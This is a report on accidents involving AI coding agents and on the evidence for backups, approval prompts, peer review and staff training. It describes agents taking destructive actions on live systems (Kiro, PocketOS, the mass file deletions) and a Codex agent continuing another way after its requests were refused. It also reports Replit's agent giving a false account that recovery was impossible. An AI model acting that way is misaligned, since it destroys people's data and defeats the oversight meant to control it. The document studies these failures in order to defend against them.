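Grigorev's accident at DataTalks.Club was similar. Nolan (2026), in *An AI agent destroyed this coder's entire database*, reports that a setup mistake on a new laptop caused the automation to misidentify which systems were real, so it erased the live site instead of removing duplicates. The separation between systems depended on an incorrect label.

### Amazon's outages

Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud division, has far more experience with these controls than a lone developer, but it had a similar accident. The Financial Times reported it on 20 February 2026, citing four people familiar with the matter. According to The Decoder's summary of that report, *AWS AI coding tool decided to "delete and recreate" a customer-facing system*, engineers let Amazon's own coding agent, Kiro, change a live system in mid-December 2025. Kiro decided to "delete and recreate the environment"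 (the servers and settings that a service runs on), and the service was interrupted for 13 hours. Rebuilding an environment is a reasonable way to clear a fault in a test system, but in a live system customers lose the service until the rebuild is finished.

AWS would normally have required a second person to approve the change. According to the Financial Times, the engineers did not need that approval, and AWS treated the agent as an extension of its operator, with the same permissions. Amazon told the newspaper that the engineer had "broader permissions than expected", which probably explains how the change could go ahead. A two-person approval rule is dependable only if the system rejects changes that one person makes alone. Otherwise the engineer has to remember the rule, and an agent using the engineer's permissions may never encounter it.

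Amazon disputes the newspaper's description. In a public statement, it attributed the outage to user error, specifically a misconfigured role (a named set of permissions), and said the same thing could have happened with any developer tool or manual action. The outage affected only Cost Explorer, which customers use to track their spending, in one of 39 regions. Amazon says it received no customer inquiries about the outage. It nevertheless added safeguards, including mandatory peer review for access to production systems.

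The two accounts differ more in how they describe the incident than in the facts they report. Both describe an engineer with too much access, and Amazon's remedy addresses that problem. Amazon is also right that a person with the same role could have deleted the environment. But the role only made the deletion possible, and the newspaper's sources say that Kiro chose to do so, which Amazon's statement does not address. The company says it has seen no evidence that mistakes are more common with AI tools, but it gives no figures, so outsiders cannot tell whether an engineer working without Kiro would have been less likely to delete the environment.

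They also disagree about a second incident. Several employees told the Financial Times that another Amazon coding tool, Q Developer, had been involved in an earlier outage. Amazon first replied that the incident did not affect a "customer facing AWS service", and its public statement then called the claim of a second event affecting AWS entirely false. The public statement seems to rule out even an outage of an internal system, which the first reply did not.

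Amazon was encouraging its engineers to use these tools at the time. The Financial Times article *Tech giant blames 'user error, not AI error' for incident in December* reports that the company had a target for 80% of developers to use AI for coding at least once a week and closely tracked adoption. Engadget's *13-hour AWS outage reportedly caused by Amazon's own AI tools* presents the target as a goal for Kiro in particular. No report shows that the target influenced the engineers in December. Still, a manager who has to meet such a target has a reason to avoid checks, because they make the agent harder to use.

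Amazon's retail website and app went down for nearly six hours in March 2026. The Financial Times' *Amazon holds engineering meeting following AI-related outages* quotes a briefing note on a "trend of incidents" with a "high blast radius", meaning that each fault affected many systems or customers. The note listed "Gen-AI assisted changes" among the factors. *Amazon puts humans further back in the loop* (Roytburg, 2026) adds that someone removed the reference to AI before the meeting. According to the Financial Times, Dave Treadwell, the senior vice-president who called the meeting, wrote that junior and mid-level engineers needed a more senior engineer to sign off any AI-assisted change.

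Amazon told Fortune (2026) that it has no such requirement. In its own reply, Amazon calls reports of new approval rules false and says only one of the incidents involved an AI tool and none involved AI-written code. The accounts would be consistent if Treadwell announced a rule that the company then dropped or never put into force, but Amazon does not say this happened. Roytburg cites a less specific plan, reported by CNBC, for "controlled friction" when engineers change the most important parts of the shop.

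In the one incident that Amazon does connect with AI, an engineer followed bad advice that an AI tool had inferred from an outdated internal wiki. A sign-off rule for AI-assisted changes could easily miss this, because an engineer who reads the advice and types the commands by hand may not think of the change as AI-assisted. It would be safer to base the choice of approver on what a change can damage, regardless of who or what wrote it. Amazon adds that its systems let the error have a broader impact than it should have, which a second sign-off would not have fixed.

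### Whether approval prevents failures

A staged release limits how many customers a faulty change affects. A company with 1,000 servers might install a change on ten of them, watch for errors for an hour, and continue only if it finds none. If the change breaks every request those ten servers handle, it affects about 1% of customers before the team withdraws it. This works well for new code but doesn't protect against a command that deletes a database on which all 1,000 servers depend.

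A second person can catch such a command in review, but only if they understand it. David Loker, a vice-president at CodeRabbit, told Nolan about AI-written code that looked valid but rested on false assumptions about the company's system. The code might have passed a quick review, and it would have taken down the live database. CodeRabbit sells code review, so Loker has an interest in telling such stories. The company also examined 470 proposed changes to open-source projects and found about 1.7 times as many problems in AI-written code as in human-written code. More problems per change mean more work for reviewers, and the number of changes is also rising. One Amazon engineer told Nolan that people had come to rely on AI so much that they "stop reviewing the code altogether".

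The best-known research on formal approval comes from DORA (DevOps Research and Assessment), a programme, now part of Google, that surveys software teams about how they work and how often their changes fail. In *Accelerate* (2018), Nicole Forsgren, Jez Humble and Gene Kim drew on more than 23,000 responses from over 2,000 organisations. They compared teams that needed approval from an outside manager or board for every change, teams that needed it only for high-risk changes, teams that relied on review by colleagues, and teams with no approval process.

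Outside approval was correlated with slower delivery, less frequent releases and slower recovery from failures, but not with the change failure rate, the share of changes that damage the service and need repair. Teams that used peer review, or had no approval process, performed better overall. DORA's 2019 *State of DevOps* report again found no evidence that formal outside approval is associated with fewer failures. Organisations that required it for significant changes were 2.6 times more likely to be low performers.

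One explanation is that a board sees many changes and knows little about each. Waiting for its meetings also encourages teams to release their work in large batches, where faults are harder to find. But the surveys are weak evidence of cause. The teams reported their own results, and a company may have set up a board because its systems were already fragile. A failure rate also counts a broken button and a lost database equally. A board that stopped one catastrophe a year could be worth having, even though the rate would barely change.

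The surveys used here also predate coding agents, which can produce changes much faster than a person can read them. The surveys support AWS's peer review more than sign-off by distant managers. A senior engineer who works on the same system counts as a peer reviewer, while one who approves changes for a dozen unfamiliar teams is closer to an approval board.

### Stopping an agent that is already running

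Besides reviewing changes in advance, the company should name a person for each shift who may stop a running agent without asking a manager. That person should cancel the agent's credentials, because a typed request to stop works only if the model complies. They also have to stop any programs the agent has started, since a script can keep running after the agent has stopped. Stopping an agent may leave work half done, such as a database with only some of its records converted, so the person on duty needs to know how to restore the system.

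A person can step in when an agent sends wrong emails all afternoon, but a fast deletion calls for an automatic limit. In the September case, the agent deleted 48,218 files in 103 seconds, or about 468 a second. If the pace was steady, a limit that blocked further deletions after the first 100 would have stopped it in about a fifth of a second. The limit would have to be in the storage system, because the harness may have received only a single command to run a script. It would not have helped at PocketOS, where one request deleted everything.

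### Backups the agent cannot reach

Organisations should keep backups under an account whose credentials the agent cannot find, and set the storage to block deletions for a fixed period.

William Baude, a law professor at the University of Chicago, lost a syllabus and a year of lecture notes in November 2026 after asking Claude to renumber pages. Tom's Hardware reports that the files were later recovered through Dropbox, an online storage service. Cross attributes the recovery to Dropbox's version history, which the agent could not reach. A service that keeps two folders identical normally copies deletions too, so recovery depends on the older versions it retains more than on the online copy. Version history protected Baude's files without requiring him to foresee anything about the agent.

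The developer with the 48,000 files also had a Git version history, but it was on the same machine and had no remote backup. The deletion damaged the history so badly that the developer could not recover it. Git protects against bad edits as long as a copy exists somewhere else.

A separate backup can fail as well. In October 2026, the Swedish newspaper Aftonbladet reported that an AI agent had deleted the finished edit of the second season of the reality television show *The Challenge Sverige*. According to Gil, the newspaper's unnamed sources said that the production company, Mastiff, had given the agent access to its server. The broadcaster, TV4, later said it had investigated and found that the cause was "the human factor" at Mastiff and "not AI". The case should therefore not count as a confirmed agent accident.

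No one disputes that the backup failed. TV4's programme director, Mia Lindqvist, said the big problem was that it "didn't work". The raw footage survived, so the producers could edit the season again, but TV4 moved the premiere from 22 November to 2027. A trial restoration might have revealed the fault while the finished edit still existed. Whoever runs the trial should restore the files to an empty machine and open them, because a success message may only mean that a program finished running.

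The interval between backups determines how much work an organisation can lose. If it makes a copy every midnight, a deletion at 6 p.m. loses 18 hours of work. How long the organisation keeps each copy matters when nobody notices the damage at once. If an agent replaces real figures with invented ones and the organisation keeps copies for 30 days, after a month every copy contains the invented figures. Restoring a backup also cannot retract a sent email or make a disclosed password secret again.

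After an accident, the agent is a poor source on whether recovery is possible. Replit's agent told Lemkin that restoring the earlier version would not work, but he tried it and got the data back.

### What the limits cost

Every limit also reduces what the agent can do. An agent that cannot change the live system cannot repair it overnight, and one that needs approval has to wait for a reviewer. Some of the IBM developers had the same complaint about their controls. People may also switch off limits that are too tight, as the Cursor user did by disabling deletion protection.

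Review is probably the most burdensome of these measures, because it takes the time of people who are already busy. If a team makes 40 AI-assisted changes a day and a senior engineer spends 15 minutes reviewing each, review takes ten hours a day, which is more than one person's working time. In a July 2025 survey by the cloud company Fastly, which Nolan cites, nearly 30% of senior developers said that correcting AI output used up most of the time it had saved, compared with 17% of junior developers. A rule that sends every change to senior staff therefore adds work for the group that reports this problem more often.

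Other limits, such as independent backups and a delay before deletions become final, require money and storage but hardly restrict the agent's ordinary work. A disposable test system can even justify giving the agent more freedom, such as letting it delete and rebuild everything there without asking. However, a test copy never matches the live system exactly, and somebody has to keep it up to date.

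An organisation with little time should therefore start with backups and separation, then remove the permissions that nobody would miss. It can reserve a second person's review for changes that are hard to reverse or affect many customers. Kiro's deletion of a live environment would have needed review because it was hard to reverse, even though it affected only one service in one region. A correction to the wording of a help page would not need review, and an engineer who had to wait a day for permission to publish it would learn to look for a way round the rule.

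## Human approval of agents' actions

Review by a second person and permission prompts both let a human judge an agent's action before it could do damage. A permission prompt is often the only time anyone sees the action before it happens. Experiments published in 2026 found that people approve many dangerous actions, especially after they have answered dozens of prompts. They do better when they can see what an action would change. Organisations therefore have to choose which decisions are worth a person's attention.

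### Four forms of oversight

People can approve each action, approve a plan before work starts, watch the agent as it works and interrupt it if necessary, or review the finished work. The reviewer needs something different in each case to stop an accident.

| Form of oversight | What the reviewer must know | Time needed | Authority needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approval of each action | What the action will change and whether anyone can undo it | Enough to check while the agent waits | To refuse the action and other routes to the same result |
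| Approval of a plan | Which systems the agent will touch and what it will do if a step fails | Enough to question the plan before work starts | To change the plan and demand a new request if the agent departs from it |
| Supervision with power to interrupt | What the agent is doing now and what normal work looks like | Constant attention, and harm slow enough to interrupt | To stop the agent without asking a manager |
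| Review of finished work | What the task required, with evidence other than the agent's own report | Enough to test the result before anyone relies on it | To reject the work and delay its release |

Requiring approval for each action gives a person the most chances to prevent damage, because the agent has to wait for an answer, but the agent also has to respect a refusal. Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Let the Agent Do It?*, interviewed 18 software practitioners and then surveyed 115. After one interviewee refused several requests from OpenAI's coding agent Codex, it stopped asking and continued another way. The interviewee could not tell whether the new approach respected the refusals. Salerno and colleagues want harnesses to let people rule out a whole approach, such as anything that requires a password, as well as a single command.

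Approving a plan interrupts people less than approving each action, and lets them consider the whole job. However, a plan describes what the agent will do if nothing unexpected happens. The PocketOS agent could have presented a sensible plan for its work in staging, since it decided to delete the volume only after it met a login problem. *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu, 2026) reports interviews with 17 experienced developers, 12 of them from Microsoft, where the researchers also worked. Several developers judged finished work by the agent's plan, assuming the agent had followed it, and so would miss a departure like the one at PocketOS.

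The same developers rarely watched an agent live. They noticed trouble through rough signs, such as an unusually long run, and some found it easier to restart a confused agent than to correct it. In the survey by Salerno and colleagues, 69% of respondents said they interrupt or redirect agents when necessary. Both findings can be true, because people can interrupt an agent occasionally without watching it closely. Live supervision works better for slow mistakes than for deletions that take seconds. *Regulating AI Agents* (2026) adds that several agents working together at machine speed are even harder for a person to follow.

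Reviewing finished work cannot prevent an agent from deleting a file, but it can keep faulty code from reaching customers. In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) gave 36 people programming tasks to complete with a coding agent. The agent's code was sometimes correct, sometimes failed visibly, and sometimes contained a defect that the available checks did not catch. Participants readily identified the visible failures but often missed the hidden defects while feeling highly confident. Some who missed a defect had run only generic checks, and others had seen evidence of it but misread it.

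Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output even when there is evidence that it is wrong. Approval fatigue grows with the number of requests, so an organisation can reduce it by asking people less often, but automation bias can impair even the first review of the day. Reviewers need evidence that does not come from the agent, such as a test they chose themselves or a count of the records before and after the agent's action. A log of a reviewer opening files and running commands does little to show that the reviewer evaluated the agent's work.

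### What a permission prompt shows

*When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) tested how much the content of an approval prompt matters. Its 80 volunteers each used one of four displays to approve or refuse 12 requests, half of which would have broken a limit that the user had set. In one scenario, the user had allowed the agent to send an auditor only summary totals. The agent then asked to send a file with an ordinary name, but it had built the file from the raw invoices.

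| What the reviewer saw | Unsafe requests approved | Harmless requests approved | Median time per decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short description of the action | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16 seconds |
| Exact details of the action | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23 seconds |
| Details, the user's limits and a full log | 32.5% | 87.5% | 39 seconds |
| The same facts, with the consequence stated | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33 seconds |

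Most of the improvement came from giving people more facts. Stating the consequence seems to have helped further, but with only 20 people per display, the gain could be due to chance. The adjusted 95% interval runs from 20 percentage points fewer unsafe approvals to 4 points more. Even with the best display, people approved about a quarter of the unsafe requests.

Reviewers would probably do worse in real work, because unsafe requests are rare there. If one request in 1,000 were unsafe, a reviewer who behaved like the participants with the best display would refuse about 142 harmless requests and have a three-in-four chance of stopping the unsafe one. Few people would tolerate refusing so many harmless requests for long, so reviewers would start to refuse fewer requests and miss more unsafe ones.

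Many products still give people little information about the actions they are asked to approve. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) found that most approval prompts in commercial products show a raw command on a single line, though file edits more often come with a preview of the changes. Zhong and colleagues give the example of a prompt to run a setup script, which looks routine even though the script can contain any instruction.

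Salerno and colleagues recommend that approval prompts show whether an action is reversible and how to reverse it. Their respondents already care about this, since 77% check requests to write, delete or gain extra privileges more carefully than others. However, the harness may not have this information. For example, a hosting company that keeps deleted volumes for 48 hours would have to supply that fact in a form the harness can display.

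### An experiment with 1,053 testers

Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (August 2026) reports the largest test of permission prompts. A research company recruited 1,053 paid professional testers to do coding work in a test environment. Partway through each session, one permission prompt showed a clearly dangerous command in place of the real one. Nothing dangerous would run if the tester approved it. The testers knew they were being evaluated, but not that the evaluation concerned their answers to prompts.

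Only 143 of the testers (13.6%) refused the command. Anthropic's automatic check, which can approve or block actions in place of the user, stopped 937 of the same commands (89%). People stopped about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session but about 5% after 50 or more prompts, while the automatic check's rate stayed the same.

The fall from 17% to 5% is consistent with approval fatigue, but part of it may arise because people who click quickly also get through more prompts. Placing the dangerous command at random would help to separate the two explanations, but Anthropic does not report whether it did so.

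According to the published counts, the testers would also have added little to the automatic check. They refused six of the 116 commands that it missed, or about 5%, and approved 800 that it blocked. Together, the testers and the check would have stopped 943 commands, or 89.6%.

The experiment could understate or overstate how well people review commands at work. The testers had no data of their own at stake, and a person guarding a live customer database might read more carefully. But the testers knew they were being evaluated, and the command was clearly dangerous, which is not true of every real mistake.

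People did much better in some other experiments. Yan (2026), in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, studied people without software backgrounds who supervised a simulated personal assistant through a day of 18 actions. Seven of the actions, such as reading private messages or buying a lounge pass, went beyond the assignment. Participants who had to approve every action stopped 60% of those seven. Hossain's volunteers stopped 45% of unsafe requests even with the shortest description. In both studies, participants' only task was to judge at most 18 requests. Anthropic's testers were trying to get coding work done, which is closer to how most people encounter these prompts.

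### Approvals in everyday use

Anthropic reports that users of Claude Code approve 97% of permission prompts. It acknowledges that most commands are harmless, so this figure alone does not show that users are careless. If one command in 1,000 were dangerous, a perfect reviewer would approve 99.9%.

Users reject 39% of the plans that the agent presents for approval. A rejection often means only that the user would prefer another design, so the difference between the two rates does not directly measure a difference in vigilance. The rejections do suggest that people read plans and have opinions about them. Many users see few prompts, because a quarter of interactive sessions start with the prompts switched off.

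Anthropic also examined real sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety system had flagged for review, from accounts whose owners had agreed to such use of their data. A model graded the harm in each session from 0 to 10, where 7 meant damage as serious as deleting rows from a production database. Among these flagged sessions, 6.3% of those with manual approval and 2.4% of those with the automatic check contained a harmful action at that level or above that the user had not explicitly requested.

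These percentages are shares of flagged sessions, not of all sessions, so they can differ even if the two modes are equally safe. Suppose people ran 10,000 sessions in each mode and six in each group did serious harm. If the safety system flagged 100 manual sessions and 250 automatic ones, including all the harmful ones, the rates would be 6% and 2.4%. Users also chose their own mode, so the two groups may have been doing different work. The grading model could also have made mistakes.

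Anthropic was assessing its own product, and it benefits if customers let agents run longer. It made the automatic check the default for individual and team customers that same month. An outside group should repeat the comparison, preferably by randomly assigning users to each mode and counting harm in every session.

Anthropic's earlier post, *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, reported that the automatic check missed 17% of 52 real actions in which an agent had gone beyond its instructions. The post warned that the check does not replace careful human review of high-stakes infrastructure, and the August announcement recommends that people review high-stakes changes to production themselves. The evidence supports the automatic check over hurried human approval, but does not show how it compares with review by an attentive owner who has three decisions to make that day.

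### Code reviewers who approve more over time

Experienced engineers who review code have more time than someone answering a prompt, but their habits may also change. *Habituation at the Gate* (Yu, Jia and colleagues, 2026) studied 400 people who had each reviewed at least ten agent-written changes to public software projects. The data cover 11,429 reviews over seven months of 2025, with each person's reviews split into an earlier and a later period.

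Approvals rose from 30.1% to 36.8% of reviews, and requests for changes fell from 11.2% to 5.6%. Reviewers' comments also fell, from about 1.0 per review in the first tenth of their reviews to 0.8 in the last tenth. Yet the median time from when a change was submitted to when it was reviewed grew from 3.9 to 13.5 hours.

Yu and colleagues consider three explanations. Reviewers may have learned from experience that the agents' code deserved more trust. A growing backlog may have made them slower to reach each change and readier to approve it. Or they may have become habituated and stopped looking closely after many uneventful reviews. The researchers favour habituation under a growing workload, because comments fell most among the reviewers whose approvals rose most.

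Better code also needs fewer comments, which weakens that argument. Approval of human-written changes in the same projects fell over the period, so the reviewers had not become more lenient about everything. One would also expect this if the agents had improved, and their makers did update them in 2025. The study did not measure code quality, so it cannot show whether reviewers became more lenient towards agents or the agents wrote better code.

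*Beyond Lexical Metrics* (Yu, Liu and Zhang, September 2026), a follow-up study, confirmed the rise in approvals but not a decline in the language of the comments. Later comments had as varied a vocabulary as earlier ones, contained as much technical detail, and asked for specific action about as often. Their average length stayed at about 17.5 words. At 0.8 comments per review, that makes 14 words per review, close to the 13.5 in the original study. Reviewers therefore seem to have written fewer comments without making them less substantive.

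This makes habituation somewhat less likely, although a reviewer who approves without looking leaves no comment to analyse. The follow-up used the same reviews and shares two authors with the original, so it is not an independent replication. To find out whether the extra approvals did harm, somebody would have to count the faults that later appeared in approved changes.

### Approving less and interrupting more

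Experienced users may be changing how they supervise agents rather than giving up supervision. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) found that new users of Claude Code let it run without asking for any approvals in about 20% of sessions, compared with over 40% among users with roughly 750 sessions of experience. But users also interrupted the agent more often as they gained experience, with interruptions rising from 5% of turns to about 9%, where a turn is the agent's work in response to one message.

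Anthropic interprets this as a change of strategy, in which people stop approving each step and instead intervene when something goes wrong. That interpretation is plausible, and the change would be a sensible use of attention. It would also explain part of the rise in interruptions, because someone who approves every action can refuse one at the prompt and has less need to interrupt.

Experienced users may exercise less control than before, even though they interrupt more turns. The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else* points out that both interruption rates are low. A turn may also contain more actions when the agent no longer has to ask for approval, so interruptions could rise per turn but fall per action. To illustrate with invented turn lengths, if new users interrupted 5% of turns with ten actions each, they would step in once every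 200 actions. If experienced users interrupted 9% of turns with 30 actions each, they would step in about once every 333 actions.

Experienced users may also have learned which tasks an agent can safely do unsupervised. The study counts interruptions but does not show how many came in time to prevent damage, so it is better evidence of how users supervise agents than of how safe that supervision is.

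### Fewer approvals, in better places

An organisation can start by removing approval prompts for actions that cannot do much harm, such as reading public documentation. Access limits and automatic checks can handle most other actions. The remaining prompts should cover actions that a person can judge and that matter if they go wrong.

Letting users set their own rules in advance may not help. Yan had one group of participants choose "allow", "ask" or "never" for four kinds of action: spending money, sending or publishing information, deleting things, and accessing private information. This reduced the average number of prompts from 18 to 10.9, but the group stopped only 40% of the actions that went beyond the assignment, compared with 60% among participants who were asked to approve each action.

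The participants mostly postponed the decision, choosing "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules. When the simulated agent then asked about an action outside the assignment, they approved it two-thirds of the time. They may have felt that writing the rule had dealt with the risk, though the study does not establish this. Yan recruited some of this group later, without random assignment, which slightly weakens the comparison. People in all the groups reported a strong sense of control, so a survey of satisfied users would not have revealed the problem.

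Organisations should set firm rules for agents centrally. An administrator can forbid an agent to delete live databases, so that no tired user has to decide whether to allow it. Administrators can also choose the approval mode for everyone. Otherwise, the company gets the provider's default, which may change, as it did for many Claude Code users in August.

Fewer prompts do not guarantee better decisions. In another of Yan's groups, a model approved eight routine actions and sent the other ten to the participant, including all seven that went beyond the assignment. Participants stopped 54% of those seven, slightly less than the share stopped by the group that saw all 18 requests. A day of 18 actions may be too short for fatigue to set in, so reducing prompts could matter more over a working week.

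Reviewers also need a limit on their workload. The median decision took 33 seconds with Hossain's best display, so 200 prompts a day would take 110 minutes. With the shortest description, the median was 16 seconds, and the same prompts would take 53 minutes. A reviewer with a deadline will be tempted to use the shortest description or skip review. One developer told Salerno and colleagues that with three hours left to deliver, "I'm not going to read anything." A manager who wants real review has to count it as work and let the reviewer delay a release.

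Yu and colleagues recommend rotating reviewers, having someone else examine long runs of approvals, and showing reviewers their own approval rates alongside the faults that emerged later. One drawback of rotation is that newcomers know less about the system. The comparison with later faults seems the most useful of these measures, because a rising approval rate may reflect better code. A company could also borrow Anthropic's method and occasionally show its staff a fake dangerous request that cannot run. This would measure attention directly, and training could then focus on the kinds of request that people miss.

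### Keeping people in charge of irreversible actions

There is a good case for requiring a person's approval before an agent does something that nobody can undo, such as erasing the only copy of a database or sending a large payment. This holds even if an automatic check catches more errors than people do and the law doesn't require human oversight.

An organisation can use both an automatic check and a human reviewer, with the reviewer deciding after the check has run. Even a reviewer who catches only a few of the remaining mistakes may then be worth paying for. In an example with invented figures, an agent proposes 1,000 irreversible actions a year, and two of them are mistakes that would each cost $1 million. A check that stops 89% of mistakes leaves an expected loss of $220,000 a year. A reviewer who catches 5% of what the check missed, as Anthropic's testers did, saves $11,000 a year,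 and one who catches 30% saves $66,000. If each review takes five minutes and the reviewer's time costs $100 an hour, the reviews cost about $8,300 a year.

The result depends on the error rate. If mistakes were ten times rarer, the reviews would cost more than they saved even at 30%. The example also assumes that the reviewer is as careful as someone working without the check. Because of automation bias, a reviewer who knows that a machine has already approved the request may barely read it.

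The check also lacks access to some relevant facts. An employee may know that the auditors asked yesterday for the records the agent is about to delete, or that the customer has changed their mind about the payment. Anthropic's testers had no such knowledge, so their poor results are weak evidence about what a system's owner could contribute.

A further reason for human approval is that a single automatic check may serve every agent in a company and in many other companies. If an update stops the check from detecting one kind of deletion, the same error can recur wherever the check is used until someone notices. Tired reviewers also make mistakes, but they do not all start making the same one at the same time.

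Responsibility is another reason for human approval. *When Agents Act Unwatched* (2026) distinguishes oversight, which can stop an action, from governance, which makes an organisation answer for it. Whether to destroy a customer's records depends partly on what the organisation owes the customer, so accurately spotting dangerous commands is not enough to decide it. Someone with authority to speak for the organisation should make the decision and be able to explain it afterwards.

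This argument justifies requiring approval only if the approver can make a real decision. An approver who receives 200 requests a day, sees only a one-line command for each and has a manager who complains about every delay is mainly there to take the blame. The approver should see what will be deleted, whether a tested backup exists and who else depends on the data, and should be free to wait until the next morning to answer. A company that cannot spare anyone for this should not give the agent permission to take these actions.

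## Staff training

People make many of the decisions that lead to accidents before a permission prompt appears, such as which task to give the agent, which computer to run it on and whether to leave access keys where it can find them. Employers hope to improve these decisions through training, which EU law requires many of them to provide. The evidence that training makes people more careful is weak, though some kinds of training look more promising than others.

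### What people would have to do differently

Training prevents accidents only if it changes what people do, starting with which tasks they delegate. Baude, the law professor, asked an agent to renumber pages, a trivial job on very important files. A trained user would consider what the agent could ruin as well as how hard the job is, and would give it a copy of the folder.

Training may help most with decisions about access, because people make them rarely and without hurry. Employees who create access tokens can learn to check what else a token allows and to keep it off any disk that an agent can read. The training has to cover the company's own systems. PocketOS would not have learned from a general course on AI that a token for web domains could also delete storage.

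Users also need practice in writing clear limits for agents. At PocketOS, the rule against destructive Git commands did not cover a deletion made without Git. A rule that forbids an effect, such as deleting anything outside one folder, covers more ways of causing the same accident. Zhong and colleagues found that even a well-worded instruction can fail, so the course should also teach users when to ask an administrator for a limit that software enforces.

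After a task, users should check the result without relying on the agent's report. If something looks wrong while the agent is running, they should cut off its access before investigating. They should report the event even if a backup repaired everything, but they are unlikely to do so if they expect a reprimand.

### A sample syllabus for three roles

A daily user, a reviewer and the manager who accepts the remaining risk make different decisions, so they need different exercises. This syllabus is an example that an organisation would adapt to its own systems.

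| Topic | Daily user | Reviewer | Manager who accepts the risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Delegation | Sort ten real tasks by the cost of the agent's worst mistake | Pass on requests about unfamiliar systems | Decide which uses to forbid |
| Access | Find every key the agent could read on the user's own computer | Trace which systems a proposed action would reach | Approve or refuse access to live systems |
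| Limits | Rewrite vague instructions so that they name the effect to avoid | Spot actions that obey a rule's wording but defeat its purpose | Learn which limits software enforces and which are only instructions |
| Checking | Compare files before and after a task | Test a result without using the agent's report | Ask for proof that a backup restores |
| Stopping and reporting | Cut off a practice agent that is deleting files | Refuse a whole approach and record why | Lead a recovery drill and respond to a reported mistake |

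A daily user might need two hours for the exercises and a reviewer half a day. The manager's exercises are the easiest to neglect, because senior people often send others on courses, but they matter because the manager decides whether reviewers have time to review. To encourage people to finish the exercises, the organisation can withhold access to live systems until they do.

### The UK government's toolkit on hidden risks

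*The Mitigating 'Hidden' AI Risks Toolkit* (Government Communications, 2025) can help an organisation decide what its training should cover. The UK government's communications service wrote it while introducing Assist, a text-generating tool now used at more than 200 public bodies. In the toolkit, hidden risks are unintended consequences that go unnoticed until they cause an obvious problem, and they often come from ordinary decisions by well-meaning people.

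A working group with a mix of technical and other staff goes through questions in six categories:

- whether people can check the quality of outputs
- whether they use the tool for jobs that suit it
- how staff and the public react to it
- how it changes the way people work
- whether it raises ethical problems
- what the organisation loses when it replaces people or relies too heavily on technology

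The group then ranks the risks it has found, plans how to reduce them and keeps them under review.

The Government Communications toolkit includes an invented case about Sarah, a manager who uses AI to score job applications. Her employer offers optional training and requires her to check every score. The scores and explanations sound plausible, so she changes nothing. The toolkit lists the optional training among the causes. It also warns that human oversight fails when people lack time, expertise or the authority to challenge the tool. Making the training compulsory would give Sarah some expertise but no extra time to check the scores.

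A team would have to add questions about access, reversibility and recovery before using the toolkit for agents. Its questions about quality cover outputs that a person can check before using them, but an agent may delete a file before anyone can check the action.

Government Communications used behavioural research, expert advice and thought experiments to write the toolkit's questions, because there were few past cases to learn from. That approach is sensible, but it does not establish that teams who answer the questions have fewer accidents. Assist has reportedly saved thousands of hours, but that figure does not measure the toolkit's effect on accidents. An evaluation would have to compare problems in teams that used the toolkit with problems in similar teams that did not.

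### The AI literacy duty in EU law

Article 4 of the EU's AI Act has imposed a duty concerning staff AI literacy since 2 February 2025. The Act defines AI literacy as the skills, knowledge and understanding that people need to deploy AI in an informed way and to be aware of its opportunities, risks and possible harm. This definition is broad enough that a course on writing better prompts could count, even though it might not help prevent accidents.

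European Union law originally required providers and deployers to take measures to ensure "a sufficient level of AI literacy" as far as they could, as quoted in Interface's *An operational framework for AI literacy in the workplace* (2026). Since 27 July 2026, *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) has required them only to take measures to "support the development of AI literacy", and they need not guarantee that any individual reaches a specific level. According to the regulation, the stricter duty did not suit every kind of organisation and was a particular burden for smaller ones.

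The difference would matter if, for example, an employee attended a reasonable course, misunderstood it and let an agent delete customer records. Under the old text, a regulator could ask whether the employer had done its best to train that employee to a sufficient level. Now the main question is whether the employer took suitable measures. The employer must still consider what its staff already know and where they will use the system, so a single slideshow for the whole company would be a poor measure if some employees run agents on live databases.

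The duty applies to providers and deployers of AI systems, including those that are not high-risk. Eduverse's *Subject matter, scope, definitions, AI literacy* reproduces the amended text, which also covers companies outside the EU if people in the EU use their system's output. A freelancer who uses an agent for paid work can be a deployer, but someone who uses one for a private hobby is not. Employers have to consider both their own staff and contractors who operate AI on their behalf. The Act exempts many systems with open-source licences, so some organisations that run open-source agents may fall outside the duty.

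An employer can show compliance by keeping records of what it taught, to whom and why. Lewis Silkin (2026), a law firm, reads the amended article as requiring documented training and awareness programmes, but not a certificate of each person's competence. Deployers of high-risk systems have stricter duties. The European Commission cautioned in its 2025 guidance, *AI Literacy*, that asking staff to read a system's instructions may not be enough. According to Data Protection Report (2025), the Commission makes no exception for people who oversee AI, since they need to understand it even more than others do.

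National market surveillance authorities, which also police product safety, began enforcing the duty on 2 August 2026. According to the freelancing site 9am.works, the Commission's updated guidance says they can impose penalties and are more likely to act when an incident can be traced to a lack of training. Employers whose agents have not yet caused harm may therefore feel little pressure to train staff. Before the amendment, CMS's *European Commission clarifies literacy requirements under the AI Act* suggested that people harmed by an untrained employee might also sue. They would now find it harder to show a breach, because employers no longer have to aim for a sufficient level of AI literacy.

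### Trained physicians who received wrong advice

A direct test of training would randomly assign people who supervise agents to take a course or not, then plant dangerous requests in their work some months later. The approval experiments by Anthropic, Hossain and Yan came close to this, but they compared displays, approval rules and automatic checks rather than trained and untrained people.

Such a trial is feasible for a large company. Anthropic's testers refused 13.6% of dangerous commands. If a course raised that to 20%, a trial would need about 1,070 people, half of them trained, to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference, and Anthropic recruited almost that many.

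Like reviewers, physicians who consult a language model have to decide whether to accept its suggestion. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a trial conducted in Pakistan between June and August 2025. All 44 participants had completed 20 hours of training on what language models can do, how to prompt them and how to evaluate their output critically.

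Each physician had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult recommendations from ChatGPT-4o. The researchers randomly gave half the physicians the original recommendations and the other half a version with deliberate errors in three of the six cases. NEJM Clinician reports that about 70% of participants chose to consult the recommendations.

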